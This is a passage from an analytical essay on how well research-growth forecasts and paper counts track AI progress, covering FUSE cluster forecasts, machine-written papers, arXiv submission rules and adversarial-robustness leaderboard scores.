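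Judging the forecasts turned out to be the main difficulty. *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research* (Klavans, Boyack and Murdick, 2020), co-written by FUSE's founding manager, describes what went wrong. Growth rates for small topics swung wildly, and information from the future leaked into the data used to train the systems. FUSE's researchers tried many measures of success before they settled on a comparison with storm warnings. When weather forecasters predict a major storm three days ahead, they are right about one time in three, and they miss about half of the storms that come.

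The critical success index (CSI) combines both kinds of error:

CSI = hits / (hits + false alarms + misses)

Suppose 100 storms arrive and forecasters predict 50 of them. If only a third of their warnings are right, they issued 150 warnings, and 100 were false alarms. The CSI is 50 / (50 + 100 + 50), or 25%, which FUSE used as its threshold for a useful forecast.

### How the cluster forecasts work

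Klavans and colleagues applied that threshold to all of science. They used an algorithm to group the papers in Scopus into clusters by their citations, so relabelling a subject should not by itself create a new cluster. For their first map, they sorted papers from 1996 to 2012 into 91,726 clusters, each on a narrow problem such as image captioning. They added each later paper to the cluster it cited most. In 2019, they used an improved algorithm to build a second map with 104,677 clusters.

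They measured growth by a cluster's share of all papers, starting from the year when that share peaked:

growth rate = (share in target year / share in peak year)^(1 / years between them) − 1

A cluster's growth counts as exceptional if its share rises by more than 8% a year from its peak to the target year, which is three years after the forecast. A cluster that is at its peak when the forecast is made must raise its share by more than 26% in three years (1.08³ ≈ 1.26). If it peaked two years earlier, its share must be more than 47% above that peak by the target year (1.08⁵ ≈ 1.47), so a cluster that merely recovers from a dip doesn't qualify. Klavans and colleagues set the 8% threshold by taking the 10% revenue growth that business analysts use to identify promising markets and subtracting about two percentage points for the growth of science as a whole.

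They tested ten indicators and kept four:

score = 0.473 × youth of the cluster's papers + 0.292 × closeness to its peak year + 0.113 × papers in top journals + 0.100 × recent shift towards citing newer work

Each indicator is measured in standard deviations from the average cluster. Closeness to the peak is 1 / (years since the peak + 1), which is 1 for a cluster at its peak and 0.25 for one that peaked three years ago. Cluster size added almost nothing once the formula included these four indicators. The two indicators with the largest weights measure growth that has already begun, so the method mostly picks out young, rising clusters and predicts that they will keep rising.

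The tests covered well over a million forecasts, made for each year from 2006 to 2015. When Klavans and colleagues included every cluster, neither map reached a CSI of 25% in any year. Small clusters were part of the reason, because a cluster of five papers counts as exceptional if it has just seven three years later. Among clusters with at least 20 papers, the first map passed 25% in most years and the second in every year. But the second map's results are less convincing, because the algorithm had used citations from later years to form its clusters.

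### Hits, misses and false alarms

The next table gives the results of forecasts made in 2014 about 2017, for computing on the first map. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Grew exceptionally | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast to grow | 111 (hits) | 148 (false alarms) | 259 |
| Not forecast to grow | 61 (misses) | 2,941 | 3,002 |
| Total | 172 | 3,089 | 3,261 |

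The forecasts were right about 93.6% of the clusters (111 + 2,941 out of 3,261). But exceptional growth is so rare that predicting it for no cluster would have been right 94.7% of the time. The CSI leaves out clusters correctly predicted not to grow exceptionally. Without those 2,941 clusters, the forecasts score 35% (111 / 320), while predicting no exceptional growth scores 0.

Results varied a good deal between fields.

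| Field | Clusters | Share that grew exceptionally | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied physics | 2,451 | 5.7% | 46% | 68% |
| Computing | 3,261 | 5.3% | 43% | 65% |
| Biochemistry | 2,685 | 3.6% | 42% | 62% |
| Basic physics | 877 | 1.1% | 36% | 50% |
| Medicine | 5,466 | 2.1% | 35% | 51% |
| Engineering | 2,907 | 5.6% | 34% | 50% |
| Infectious disease | 971 | 2.2% | 31% | 43% |
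| Sustainability | 3,618 | 3.7% | 31% | 46% |
| Politics, law and economics | 4,473 | 3.5% | 20% | 30% |

Six of the nine fields met the FUSE standard. Within computing, the method did even better in the discipline that covers computer vision and language, with 51% precision and 77% recall. Eight of its ten most confident computing forecasts came true, including those for software-defined networks and the internet of things. The basic physics result is based on only ten clusters that grew.

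These figures make the method look better than it is, for two reasons. Klavans and colleagues derived the weights from the outcomes of the 2013 and 2014 forecasts, so they partly tested the formula on the same data they used to build it. That probably matters little with four weights and about 160,000 cases. The more serious problem is that they set the number of forecasts at 1.5 times the number of clusters that turned out to grow, a number nobody could have known in 2014.

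A fair test should also compare the method with a simple rule. In the forecasts for 2013, 5,397 of the larger clusters were at their peak. Of the 1,177 larger clusters that went on to grow exceptionally, 967 were at their peak. A rule that flagged every cluster at its peak would have had a precision of 18%, a recall of 82% and a CSI of 17%. Adding up the fields in the table gives the full method a CSI of about 27% for the following year. The extra indicators seem to help, but the peak rule alone achieves more than half of that CSI. Klavans and colleagues did not report how well it would have worked to pick the clusters that had grown fastest in the previous year.

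Forecasting from past growth alone would require a much stricter cut-off than 8% a year. In an earlier version of its Map of Science, an online map of research clusters, CSET found 50,076 clusters that had grown by at least 8% a year over the previous three years, but forecast such growth for only 4,187. Among clusters with a substantial share of AI papers, 4,124 had grown that fast and 597 were forecast to. Part of the gap comes from the definitions, since CSET measured past growth from three years earlier and not from a peak.

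A follow-up study reported a score of 39.6%, up from 32.2%, after smoothing the indicators and choosing a separate pair for each of 26 fields. Boyack and Klavans (2022) published the study's data, which cover 20,747 clusters and one forecast year, 2016.

### What happened to the AI forecasts

CSET applied the method to AI in *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth* (Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues, 2021). The researchers merged four databases, including a large Chinese one, and found 600 sizeable clusters in which more than half the papers were about AI. They forecast that 161 of these (27%) would grow exceptionally between May 2020 and May 2023, compared with only 3.6% of eligible clusters across all subjects.

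Their tests of the method on earlier periods gave them reason to expect many errors. The average CSI was 17% for all clusters and 19% for AI clusters, below the FUSE threshold. The AI score ranged from 8% to 43%, mainly because the clustering algorithm starts from random choices and produced different AI clusters each time. Rahkovsky and colleagues attributed the low scores to missing citation links in the merged data. They had also replaced one of the four indicators with the recency of the papers citing a cluster, but kept the old indicator's weight of 0.1.

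The model's real forecasts were less precise than its earlier tests. ETO's *Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science* reports a precision of only about 10%, while the tests must have had a precision of at least 17%, because their CSI was 17% and a CSI can never be higher than the precision. In ETO's more recent data, just under 9% of clusters grow exceptionally. If that share also applied to the clusters the old model was judging, a flagged cluster was hardly more likely to grow exceptionally than one picked at random.

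ETO doesn't explain the drop. The pandemic disrupted publishing during the forecast period, and CSET lost access to many Chinese journals, which would have made some clusters look smaller than they were.

The 10% figure covers all subjects. If it also held for AI, only about 16 of the 161 forecasts came true. The forecasts are difficult to check one by one because ETO has since redrawn the clusters with a new method, and its map doesn't record how older clusters split or merged.

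The subjects of the forecasts allow a rougher check. The forecasts did well to place "text completion" and "neural conversation models" among the top five language clusters in 2021, since both are close to what ChatGPT made popular in late 2022. But about half of the AI clusters forecast to grow were in computer vision, and only about 12% were in language processing. Anyone using the forecasts to choose between the two fields would have leaned towards vision just before papers on language models multiplied.

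Klavans and colleagues' 2018 list had a similar gap. Its top ten AI clusters included generative adversarial networks (an image-generation method), image captioning and word embedding, but none was named after the transformer, which had been introduced the year before. Papers on the transformer may have been in the word-embedding cluster, but readers could not have known that from the list.

The low precision also undermines the study's comparison of funders. Rahkovsky and colleagues found that the European Research Council and the US National Science Foundation were more active than other funders in clusters forecast to grow. If nine out of ten such forecasts fail, the comparison is weak evidence of which funders backed research that actually grew.

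ETO has replaced the old formula with a neural network that uses 141 features of each cluster, and reports large gains in predictive power. It trained the network on 80% of clusters and tested it on the other 20%, using the same forecast years, 2015 to 2022, for both. This tests whether the network can make predictions for unfamiliar clusters, but not for an unfamiliar period. If a new product causes a surge of papers in one year, the network can learn about the surge from the training clusters and then "predict" it in the test clusters. The July 2026 update's forecasts for 2026 to 2028 will test whether the network can predict growth in a new period.

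### Which ideas researchers will combine

Other researchers have tried to predict new combinations of ideas instead of the growth of existing topics. *Predicting the Future of AI with AI* (Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues, 2022) used 143,000 arXiv papers on AI and machine learning from 1992 to 2020. The number of papers per month was doubling about every 23 months. The researchers extracted 64,719 concepts from the titles and abstracts and linked two concepts whenever a paper mentioned both, which produced almost 18 million linked pairs.

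The task was to take 10 million pairs of concepts that no paper had yet linked and rank them by how likely they were to be linked one, three or five years later. Krenn and colleagues scored the rankings by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen pair that became linked ranks above a randomly chosen pair that did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The best methods scored 0.93, and above 0.995 for pairs that would appear together in at least three papers.

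A simple baseline that added up the links each of the two concepts already had beat some of the machine-learning models. Another, which counted the concepts already linked to both, consistently scored near the best of them. This suggests that much of what can be predicted is that popular concepts will soon appear alongside almost everything else. Some of the most connected "concepts" were stock phrases such as "real world" and "experimental result", so a new link may mean very little.

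Even with an AUC of 0.93, most predicted links could be wrong, because only 1 to 3% of the pairs became linked. Suppose 2% did, or 200,000 of the 10 million. A ranking with that AUC might put 85% of them above some cut-off, along with 15% of the other pairs (the exact split depends on how the scores are distributed). That gives 170,000 correct predictions and 1.47 million false alarms, for a precision of about 10%. Precision would be higher at the top of the list, but the AUC doesn't show by how much.

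Krenn and colleagues point out that their method does not predict whether a new combination of concepts will matter, and that the most predictable combinations may be the least surprising. *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs* (2024) tries to address this by predicting which pairs of concepts will be highly cited. A network trained on data from 2016 reached an AUC of 0.948 on data from 2019. Citations are a better measure of importance than whether two concepts appear in the same abstract, but they still measure what other researchers write about.

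### Language models as forecasters

More recent work uses language models to predict research directly. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models the recent papers on one of 52 machine-learning topics and asked for five ideas that researchers would pursue over roughly the next four months. Another model then judged whether any new paper matched one of the ideas. Across 624 such trials, the small model Qwen2.5-7B had at least one match 95% of the time when it worked from a short summary of the field, compared with 76% for the larger GPT-4.1.

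A separate assessment, which ignored whether the ideas had matched, found that the smaller model's ideas were also broader. A broad idea is easy to match, just as a forecast of rain somewhere in Europe this month is nearly always right. The judge's decisions can also depend on fine distinctions. One forecast described a system that searches for jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) by planning its tactics. The judge matched it to a paper whose system chose from a fixed set of attacks, but not to one whose system discovered its own strategies. The models may also have seen some of the "future" papers during training.

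*PreScience* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from 98,000 AI papers. One of its tasks is to forecast how the share of papers on each of 202 topics will change. Another is to predict a paper's title and abstract from the earlier papers that influenced it most, though a real forecaster would not know which papers those are. On a similarity scale from 1 to 10, submitting one of those earlier papers as the prediction scored 4.3 on average, and the best system, an agent built on GPT-5, scored 5.9. When models generated a whole year of imaginary papers, these were less varied and less novel than the papers people wrote that year.

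*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts papers by topic at five leading AI conferences from 2017 to 2025 and proposes an early-warning sign that a topic is about to grow rapidly. Nine yearly counts per topic is very little data, and a pattern found in topics that have already surged will look more reliable than it is until someone tests it on later years.

### Papers are not performance

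Every score in this section compares predictions about papers with the papers published later. A forecast with a CSI of 100% would identify exactly which clusters of papers were about to grow, but not whether the technology those papers cover would improve. None of these studies compares its forecasts with a measure of the technology's performance.

Klavans and colleagues' forecasts did best in several fields whose papers are often cited in patents, such as biochemistry and computing, and worst in politics, law and economics, whose papers rarely are. They found this intriguing but did not claim that one causes the other. The result shows that growth is easier to predict in fields close to industry, but not that the clusters forecast to grow produce better technology.

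Their account of graphene suggests why the forecasts would miss the advances that matter most. After researchers found a practical way to make it in 2004, many moved over from related work, such as research on carbon nanotubes. A method that looks for young, rising clusters could have detected that migration once it was under way, but not the discovery that caused it.

To test directly whether forecasts of research growth predict technological improvement, an analyst could take technologies whose improvement engineers have measured for decades, forecast the growth of the research clusters behind each one, and check whether the technologies whose clusters are forecast to grow then improve fastest. A useful comparison would be how quickly later patents cite a technology's patents, since this tracks improvement better than the number of patents does.

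For AI, such a test would also be limited because the Emerging Technology Observatory's map leaves out unpublished research. If companies stop publishing on a topic, its cluster may shrink and the model may forecast further decline, even while work on the topic speeds up.

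## AI since 2022: unpublished research and machine-written papers

Paper counts leave out more research in AI than in most fields, because companies now build nearly all the leading models and publish less about them than they used to. Since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, researchers have also used language models to help write papers. Papers now take less work to write, so the count can rise without any increase in research.

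### Who builds and who publishes

The 2026 AI Index takes its data on models from a list that Epoch AI compiles by hand. A model qualifies if it advanced the state of the art, has historical importance or attracted many citations, so the list does not include every model. Stanford HAI reports who built the 95 models from 2025 and who wrote AI papers from 2024.

| | Notable models, 2025 | AI papers, 2024 |
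|---|---|---|
| Companies | 87 (91.6%) | 11.5% |
| Universities | 1 (1.1%) | 68.1% |
| Company–university collaborations | 5 (5.3%) | no separate figure |
| Governments, nonprofits and others | 2 (2.1%) | 20.4% |

The paper shares are unreliable, since universities' share fell implausibly fast between the last two editions. If the missing records belong mostly to universities, the contrast between who writes papers and who builds notable models is even sharper. OpenAI built the most notable models (19), followed by Google (12) and Alibaba (11). All companies together write about a ninth of the papers, so if those three stopped publishing, the total number of papers would barely change.

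University labs built about 65% of large machine learning models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. These figures come from *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024), which examined 650 notable models and counted as large those in the top quarter of their time for computing used in training. Money is the main reason for the decline. Company teams at NeurIPS in 2021 reported hardware about five times as powerful as other teams had.

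Academics responded by moving to work they could afford. Among the 25 largest subfields of machine learning, those where abstracts increasingly mentioned terms like "GPU" and "large-scale" between 2012 and 2021 tended to see larger falls in the share of papers from purely academic teams. Many academics now study models that companies have released. Google released BERT in 2018, and the number of NeurIPS papers that used or studied it or its close relatives rose from 20 in 2019 to 65 in 2021. One company's model can therefore lead to many university papers over several years.

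Companies also account for fewer of the most cited papers. Stanford HAI credits them with 19 of the top 100 AI papers from 2022 and six from 2024. That drop is probably exaggerated. Google alone contributed to seven of the 2024 papers, so the count of six must exclude papers that company researchers wrote with people elsewhere. Rankings of recent papers also change as the papers gather citations.

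### What the companies keep back

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report left out the model's size, the computing power used to train it and how OpenAI had built the training data. OpenAI cited competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its vetting of papers and introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI.

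An embargo of that kind can make a lab's output appear to fall and then double when its pace hasn't changed. Suppose a lab finishes 100 such papers a year, spread evenly, and the embargo starts in January. Only the papers finished from January to June come out that year, so the count drops to 50. The next year it returns to 100. After that the embargo no longer distorts the growth rate, but the published papers still lag the lab's current work by six months.

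Permanent secrecy distorts paper counts more than delayed publication does. Suppose universities in a field do 8,000 papers' worth of research a year and publish all of it, while companies do 2,000 papers' worth and publish 60%. The count is 9,200. If university research then grows by 10% and company research doubles, but companies cut the share they publish to 20%, the count rises by only 4%, to 9,600, while total research grows by 28%.

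Missing data has already made another popular AI chart misleading, the chart of parameter counts (the number of weights adjusted during training) in the largest models. The figures that companies report have stayed near one trillion for three years. This doesn't show that models have stopped growing, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer give parameter counts for several of their most expensive models. Outside estimates of the computing used in training have kept rising.

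Companies are withholding training code as well as parameter counts. In 2020, about half of notable models came with open training code. In 2025, developers withheld the code for 80 of 95 notable models and made it open source for four. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores the big AI companies on what they disclose about data, computing, capabilities and risks. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) reports that the average score fell from 58 points to 40 in a year, and that the companies with the most capable models often disclose the least.

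Sometimes companies withhold the result itself. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. Their models had helped to find weaknesses in cryptographic systems, which the companies had reported to the US government. The companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and that they had restricted access to the findings. The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency asked them to pause the research, but the statement announced no pause. There are good reasons not to publish a method of breaking codes, but withholding it means that an advance in both AI capability and cryptography adds nothing to the count of papers in either field.

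### How much of the text is machine-written

Nobody can reliably tell whether a language model helped to write a particular paper, but researchers can estimate the share of such papers in a large collection. Language models overuse certain ordinary words, and those words have become much more common in papers since 2022.

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, worked from 1.19 million open-access biomedical papers and a list of 379 such words. For each word they fitted a straight line to its frequency in 2018–2022 and extended the line to estimate how often people would be using it now without language models. If a share β of papers had machine help, then

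observed frequency = (1 − β) × human frequency + β × machine frequency

The machine frequency is unknown, but it cannot exceed 100%, so

β ≥ (observed − human) / (1 − human)

The word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, compared with the 33% expected from the old trend. Dividing that 17-point excess by the 67% of abstracts expected not to contain the word shows that language models had a part in at least 25% of abstracts. A single word gives a low bound because many machine-edited abstracts don't contain it. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore used sets of words large enough that almost every machine-edited text would contain at least one, which brings the bound close to the true share. In simulations with a known answer, the method was never off by more than two percentage points.

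An estimated 19% of full papers had machine help in 2023, 52% in 2024 and 77% in 2025, with the share reaching 89% in December 2025. For passages of equal length, the December figure was 68% in Discussion sections and 32% in Methods sections. Across 2025, the share of papers with machine help ranged from 28% in the United Kingdom to 85% in South Korea.

Earlier estimates were much lower. Gray (2025), in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, also used marker words and estimated that more than 10% of all papers in 2024 were LLM-assisted. Holzwarth and colleagues explain that such studies treated the gap between the observed and expected frequency of these words as the share of LLM-assisted papers, when it is only a minimum.

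Liang and colleagues (2025) used a different method, estimating word frequencies in both human-written and machine-written text and finding the mixture that best fits real papers. Their study, which is also a chapter of *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), covers 1.12 million papers and preprints up to September 2024. Machine-modified text grew fastest in computer science and was much rarer in mathematics. It was also more common in crowded research areas and among first authors who post many preprints, where paper counts are already rising fastest. The method's weakness is that its results depend on which model and instructions the researchers use to produce the machine text. Two studies of this type produced estimates of 18% and 35% for computer science abstracts from early 2024.

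Estimates vary even more by method in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026). For abstracts from January to August 2026, a cautious lower bound is 16.1%, while the method of Holzwarth and colleagues gives 72.1%.

I would trust the trend in these estimates more than any single figure. The high estimates come from extending a five-year trend in human vocabulary, and when nearly every paper contains a marker word, small errors in that extension matter a lot. If 98% of papers contain one and the extended trend implies that 90% would have without language models, the estimate is 80%. If human habits have drifted so that 94% would have, the estimate drops to 67%. People may be picking up the style of chatbots, or avoiding it, and Holzwarth and colleagues say it is unclear which effect is stronger. Surveys do support a high figure. In one from mid-2025, more than 70%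 of the researchers said they used language models for help with writing.

In all of these numbers, a Korean biologist who asks a chatbot to correct the English in a Discussion section counts the same as someone who generates a whole paper from a prompt, so the numbers don't show what share of papers a machine wrote.

### What it does to output per author

The more important question for a growth curve is whether language models lead people to write more papers. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) followed authors on three preprint servers from January 2018 to June 2024. They counted an author as having adopted language models from the first paper whose abstract showed statistical signs of their use, then compared that author's output before and after with the output of similar authors whose abstracts showed no such signs. They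 excluded the core AI fields so that the boom in AI research would not distort the result.

After researchers adopted language models, their output rose by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv (biology) and 59.8% on SSRN (mainly social science and law). The gains were largest for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, up to 89.3%, and smallest for researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, at 23.7% on arXiv. This pattern fits the idea that the models mostly save people the work of writing in a second language.

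Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim to have shown that language models caused researchers to post more papers. One difficulty is that they can detect adoption only when a researcher posts a paper. A researcher entering a busy period posts more papers and so is more likely to be detected, which makes the extra output look like a result of the language model. The data also end before the arrival of models that can run analyses and draft whole papers, so the study may understate the effect of newer models.

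Even at face value, a gain of this size raises the growth rate only while adoption is spreading. If the share of arXiv authors using the tool rises from 10% to 60% in two years, and each adopter writes 36.2% more, total papers rise by about 17% over those two years.

Kusumegi and colleagues found that more complex writing was associated with a better chance of publication in a journal or conference among papers written without machine help, but a worse chance among machine-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a leading machine learning conference, showed the same reversal. So editors can no longer learn much about a paper from its polished prose. But *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026), a study of 69,209 health informatics articles, concludes that machine assistance is not simply a mark of lower-quality work.

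AI's contributions to papers could also distort author counts, as in mathematics. According to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026), about half of new mathematics papers disclose a contribution from AI. OpenAI signs its mathematics papers as a company, while Anthropic lists its model Claude as an author. Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans. An analyst who divides papers by authors would count OpenAI's whole team as one person and give a mathematician whose only co-author is Claude credit for half the paper.

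### The surge on arXiv and the rules against it

Monthly submissions to arXiv roughly doubled in eight years, then roughly doubled again in two. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gives 9,869 submissions for September 2016, 20,569 for September 2024 and 40,363 for September 2026. Submissions grew 9.6% a year in the first period and 40% a year in the second. At the September 2026 rate, arXiv would receive another million papers in about two years. It took more than 34 years to collect the 2.98 million shown on its *Monthly Submissions* page in March 2026.

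The 17% gain in the example above would explain only about a quarter of that doubling on a logarithmic scale. The rest must come from stronger tools, more authors, or researchers who used to publish elsewhere.

Submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence section, cs.AI, grew more than sixfold in the same two years, according to Avasthi (2026). Gault (2026), writing for the news site 404 Media, applies the sixfold rise to all of computer science. That can't be right, because computer science already made up well over a third of arXiv's papers in 2024, and a sixfold rise would put it above arXiv's current total.

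arXiv and a smaller server, SocArXiv, have responded by changing what they accept.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| Late 2025 | arXiv stops taking computer science reviews and position papers that have not passed peer review |
| November 2025 to about February 2026 | SocArXiv (social science) turns away most papers on AI topics |
| January 2026 | New arXiv authors need an endorsement from an established one; an academic email address no longer suffices |
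| May 2026 | arXiv announces one-year bans for authors who submit unchecked machine output |
| 1 October 2026 | arXiv limits each submitter to two papers a month and three under consideration at once |

Each of these changes the share of research that becomes public, so each can alter the trend in paper counts. A chart of AI papers on SocArXiv will show a gap of about three months, which Cohen (2026), the server's director, explains as a pause to relieve the moderators. The rule on reviews was a smaller change than it sounds because, according to The Decoder, arXiv had never officially accepted such papers, although moderators let many through.

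The October cap has not stopped the growth so far. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions that month. October has one more day than September, so the rise per day was only about 1%, and one month is little evidence. But I don't expect the cap to reduce the total much. It allows 24 papers a year, while the average computer science author on arXiv appears on between two and three. It also applies to the person who submits, so members of a large team can take turns.

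The cap matters more for how people will read the curve later. Avasthi argues that the amount of science entering the record now depends on how much time volunteer moderators have rather than on how much science people do. September's submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets. If arXiv tightens the cap and the count levels off in 2027, the chart will look like the top of an S-curve, but the plateau will reflect the limit on moderators' time.

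Clear evidence of carelessness is still rare. arXiv's scientific director told CERN Courier (2026) that a ban requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that don't exist or instructions that the model left in the text. A study cited by The Next Web found at least one fabricated reference in one paper in 2,828 in 2023 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, a tenfold rise to 0.4% of papers. Even so, another study, co-authored by arXiv's founder Paul Ginsparg, found nearly 150,000 invented references in papers posted on four preprint servers in 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*.

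### Capability over the same period

According to the AI Index, the number of AI papers in computer science grew by 6.3% in 2024, the latest year it covers. AI performance improved much faster on some tests. Lynch reports that AI agents completed 77.3% of the real-world tasks in the benchmark Terminal-Bench by spring 2026, up from 20% in 2025, and solved 93% of cybersecurity problems, up from 15% in 2024. Progress was slower in some areas, and robots still completed only 12% of household tasks.

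The steepest rise came on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a program can work out unfamiliar environments without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. In November the foundation verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup, so the adapted one accounts for some of the result, but a rise from under 1% to 70% in eight months is still very large. However, scores on new benchmarks tend to rise steeply because the designers choose tasks that current models fail.

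The AI Index's paper counts come out too late to be useful for following such a change. Its count for 2026 will not appear until 2028 if the present schedule holds. The arXiv figures are up to date and rising fast, but much of their connection to capability probably comes from better models making papers quicker to produce.

Only evidence from inside the companies can show whether AI is now speeding up AI research, and that evidence is mixed. In November 2026 the evaluation organisation METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based partly on internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and judged that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR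 found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, so readers can't check the most important part of the assessment.

A month earlier, by contrast, Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up at its own lab, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), the lab's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building newer models was a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

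The two reports may not conflict as much as they seem. They cover different companies, and METR looked at well-specified tasks while Google used its own broad index. I give METR's estimate somewhat more weight because an outside group made it. A paper count can't settle the matter, because if AI systems do a growing share of the research inside a company, the extra work adds no authors and often no papers.

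### What open research can still show

Plenty of AI research remains public, and it may be a fair sample of the rest. Many developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and often describe how they built them. Most of the leading developers of such models are Chinese. Their models are not far behind the best closed models. Lynch puts the lead of the best American model over the best Chinese one at 2.7% in March 2026, though not every Chinese model is open. Stanford HAI also points to OLMo 3.1 Think, an open model that comes close to xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, thanks to careful selection of its training data. Readers can learn a good deal from such research about which methods work.

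Open models can even indicate how fast the frontier is advancing. If they always trail closed models by eight months, their benchmark scores rise at the same rate, eight months later. The inference fails if the gap changes, and outsiders can't tell whether it has without testing the closed models.

But this argument supports tracking how well open models perform much more than it supports counting the papers about them. The many papers on BERT show that it was useful and that academics could get access to it. If Google had not released the model, its researchers would still have had the same capability in 2018, but the 65 NeurIPS papers of 2021 would have been about something else.

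## Adversarial robustness: many papers and a public scoreboard

In adversarial robustness, a part of AI safety research, an analyst can compare the number of papers with results on a performance measure that has stayed the same for years. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, gives the example of a cat photo that a model labels as a dog after a change people can hardly see. In a self-driving car, a similar error could cause a crash.

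Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly when an attacker alters them in this way. If a model gets 95 of 100 photos right, but only 60 after an attacker alters them, its ordinary accuracy is 95% and its robust accuracy is 60%.

### Two counts of the papers

Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher now at Anthropic, kept a running list of arXiv papers on adversarial examples. Carlini (2018) calls the list unfiltered, so it includes weak and strong papers, on both attacks and defences. It had more than 1,000 entries in November 2019 and 13,697 in September 2025, when the updates stopped. According to Waseda University's *New pages*, a research group there has continued the list with a classifier trained on Carlini's entries. The group found 2,806 more papers between 15 September 2025 and 1 September 2026.

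In a test, the classifier separated Carlini's papers from others almost perfectly, but newer papers use different vocabulary. Waseda University's group keeps any paper that scores 40% or more. The August 2026 list includes many papers on jailbreaks and other attacks on language models, but also a study on detecting machine-written text in Hindi, Telugu and Tamil, which has little to do with adversarial examples.

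The other count comes from the adversarial machine learning page recently added to ETO's Research Almanac. It uses a classifier to identify English-language articles on the subject from 2019 to 2024, in journals and conferences as well as on arXiv. The page gives no world total, but it lists 8,984 articles from China, or 27%, which implies about 33,000 in all. That is more than twice as many as Carlini's list gained over a similar period, probably in part because "adversarial machine learning" usually also covers tampering with training data and attacks on privacy.

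According to the page, yearly output rose by 395% in India and 105% in China, but fell by 9% in the United States and 13% in Germany. The Emerging Technology Observatory itself warns against using these counts alone to decide which country is ahead.

Most of the papers on either list do not try to raise robust accuracy. To build *AutoAdvExBench*, a test for AI agents, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) searched arXiv and found just over 10,000 papers that seemed related to adversarial examples. Only 1,652 of them, about one in six, were possibly about defences, and that count is generous because they preferred false positives to missed papers.

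### The scoreboard

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues set up *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard, because the many papers on adversarial robustness left it unclear which defences worked. Its best-known ranking uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories such as cats and trucks. The attacker may change each colour value in an image by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. Every model gets the same automated test, and if someone finds a stronger test that lowers a model's score, the leaderboard uses the lower score.

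The table shows the best new entry for each year, using the leaderboard's dates. The last column leaves out models trained on images from outside CIFAR-10. That information comes from a copy of the leaderboard that Nicholas Carlini put online in early 2024.

| Year | Best new entry | Best new entry without added images |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 2018 | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 53.08% |
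| 2020 | 65.87% | 57.14% |
| 2021 | 66.56% | 57.71% |
| 2022 | 65.79% | 58.04% |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 57.09% |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 58.09% |
| 2025 to mid-2026 | no entries | no entries |
| People (estimate) | about 90% | |

The 2018 entry is the first strong defence, which Aleksander Madry and colleagues posted in 2017 and presented in 2018. They trained a network on altered images, and most later entries build on that idea. The estimate for people comes from a small study in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024), which also reports the record score of 73.71%. People score only about 90% because roughly a tenth of the altered images no longer match their labels.

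The record still stood in June 2026, when *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranked it first. A month later, *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 robust models on the list, none of them newer than 2024. That may be because nobody has done better or because researchers have stopped submitting models, and the leaderboard doesn't show which.

### Gain per thousand papers

Carlini's list and the leaderboard overlap for long enough to calculate how much robust accuracy rose per thousand papers. The paper count for early 2022 comes from an older copy of the *RobustBench* page, where Croce and colleagues cite Carlini's list for "more than 3'000 papers".

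| Period | Papers added | Best robust accuracy | Points gained per 1,000 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to November 2019 | about 1,000 | 0% to 59.53% | about 60 |
| To early 2022 | about 2,000 | 59.53% to 66.56% | 3.5 |
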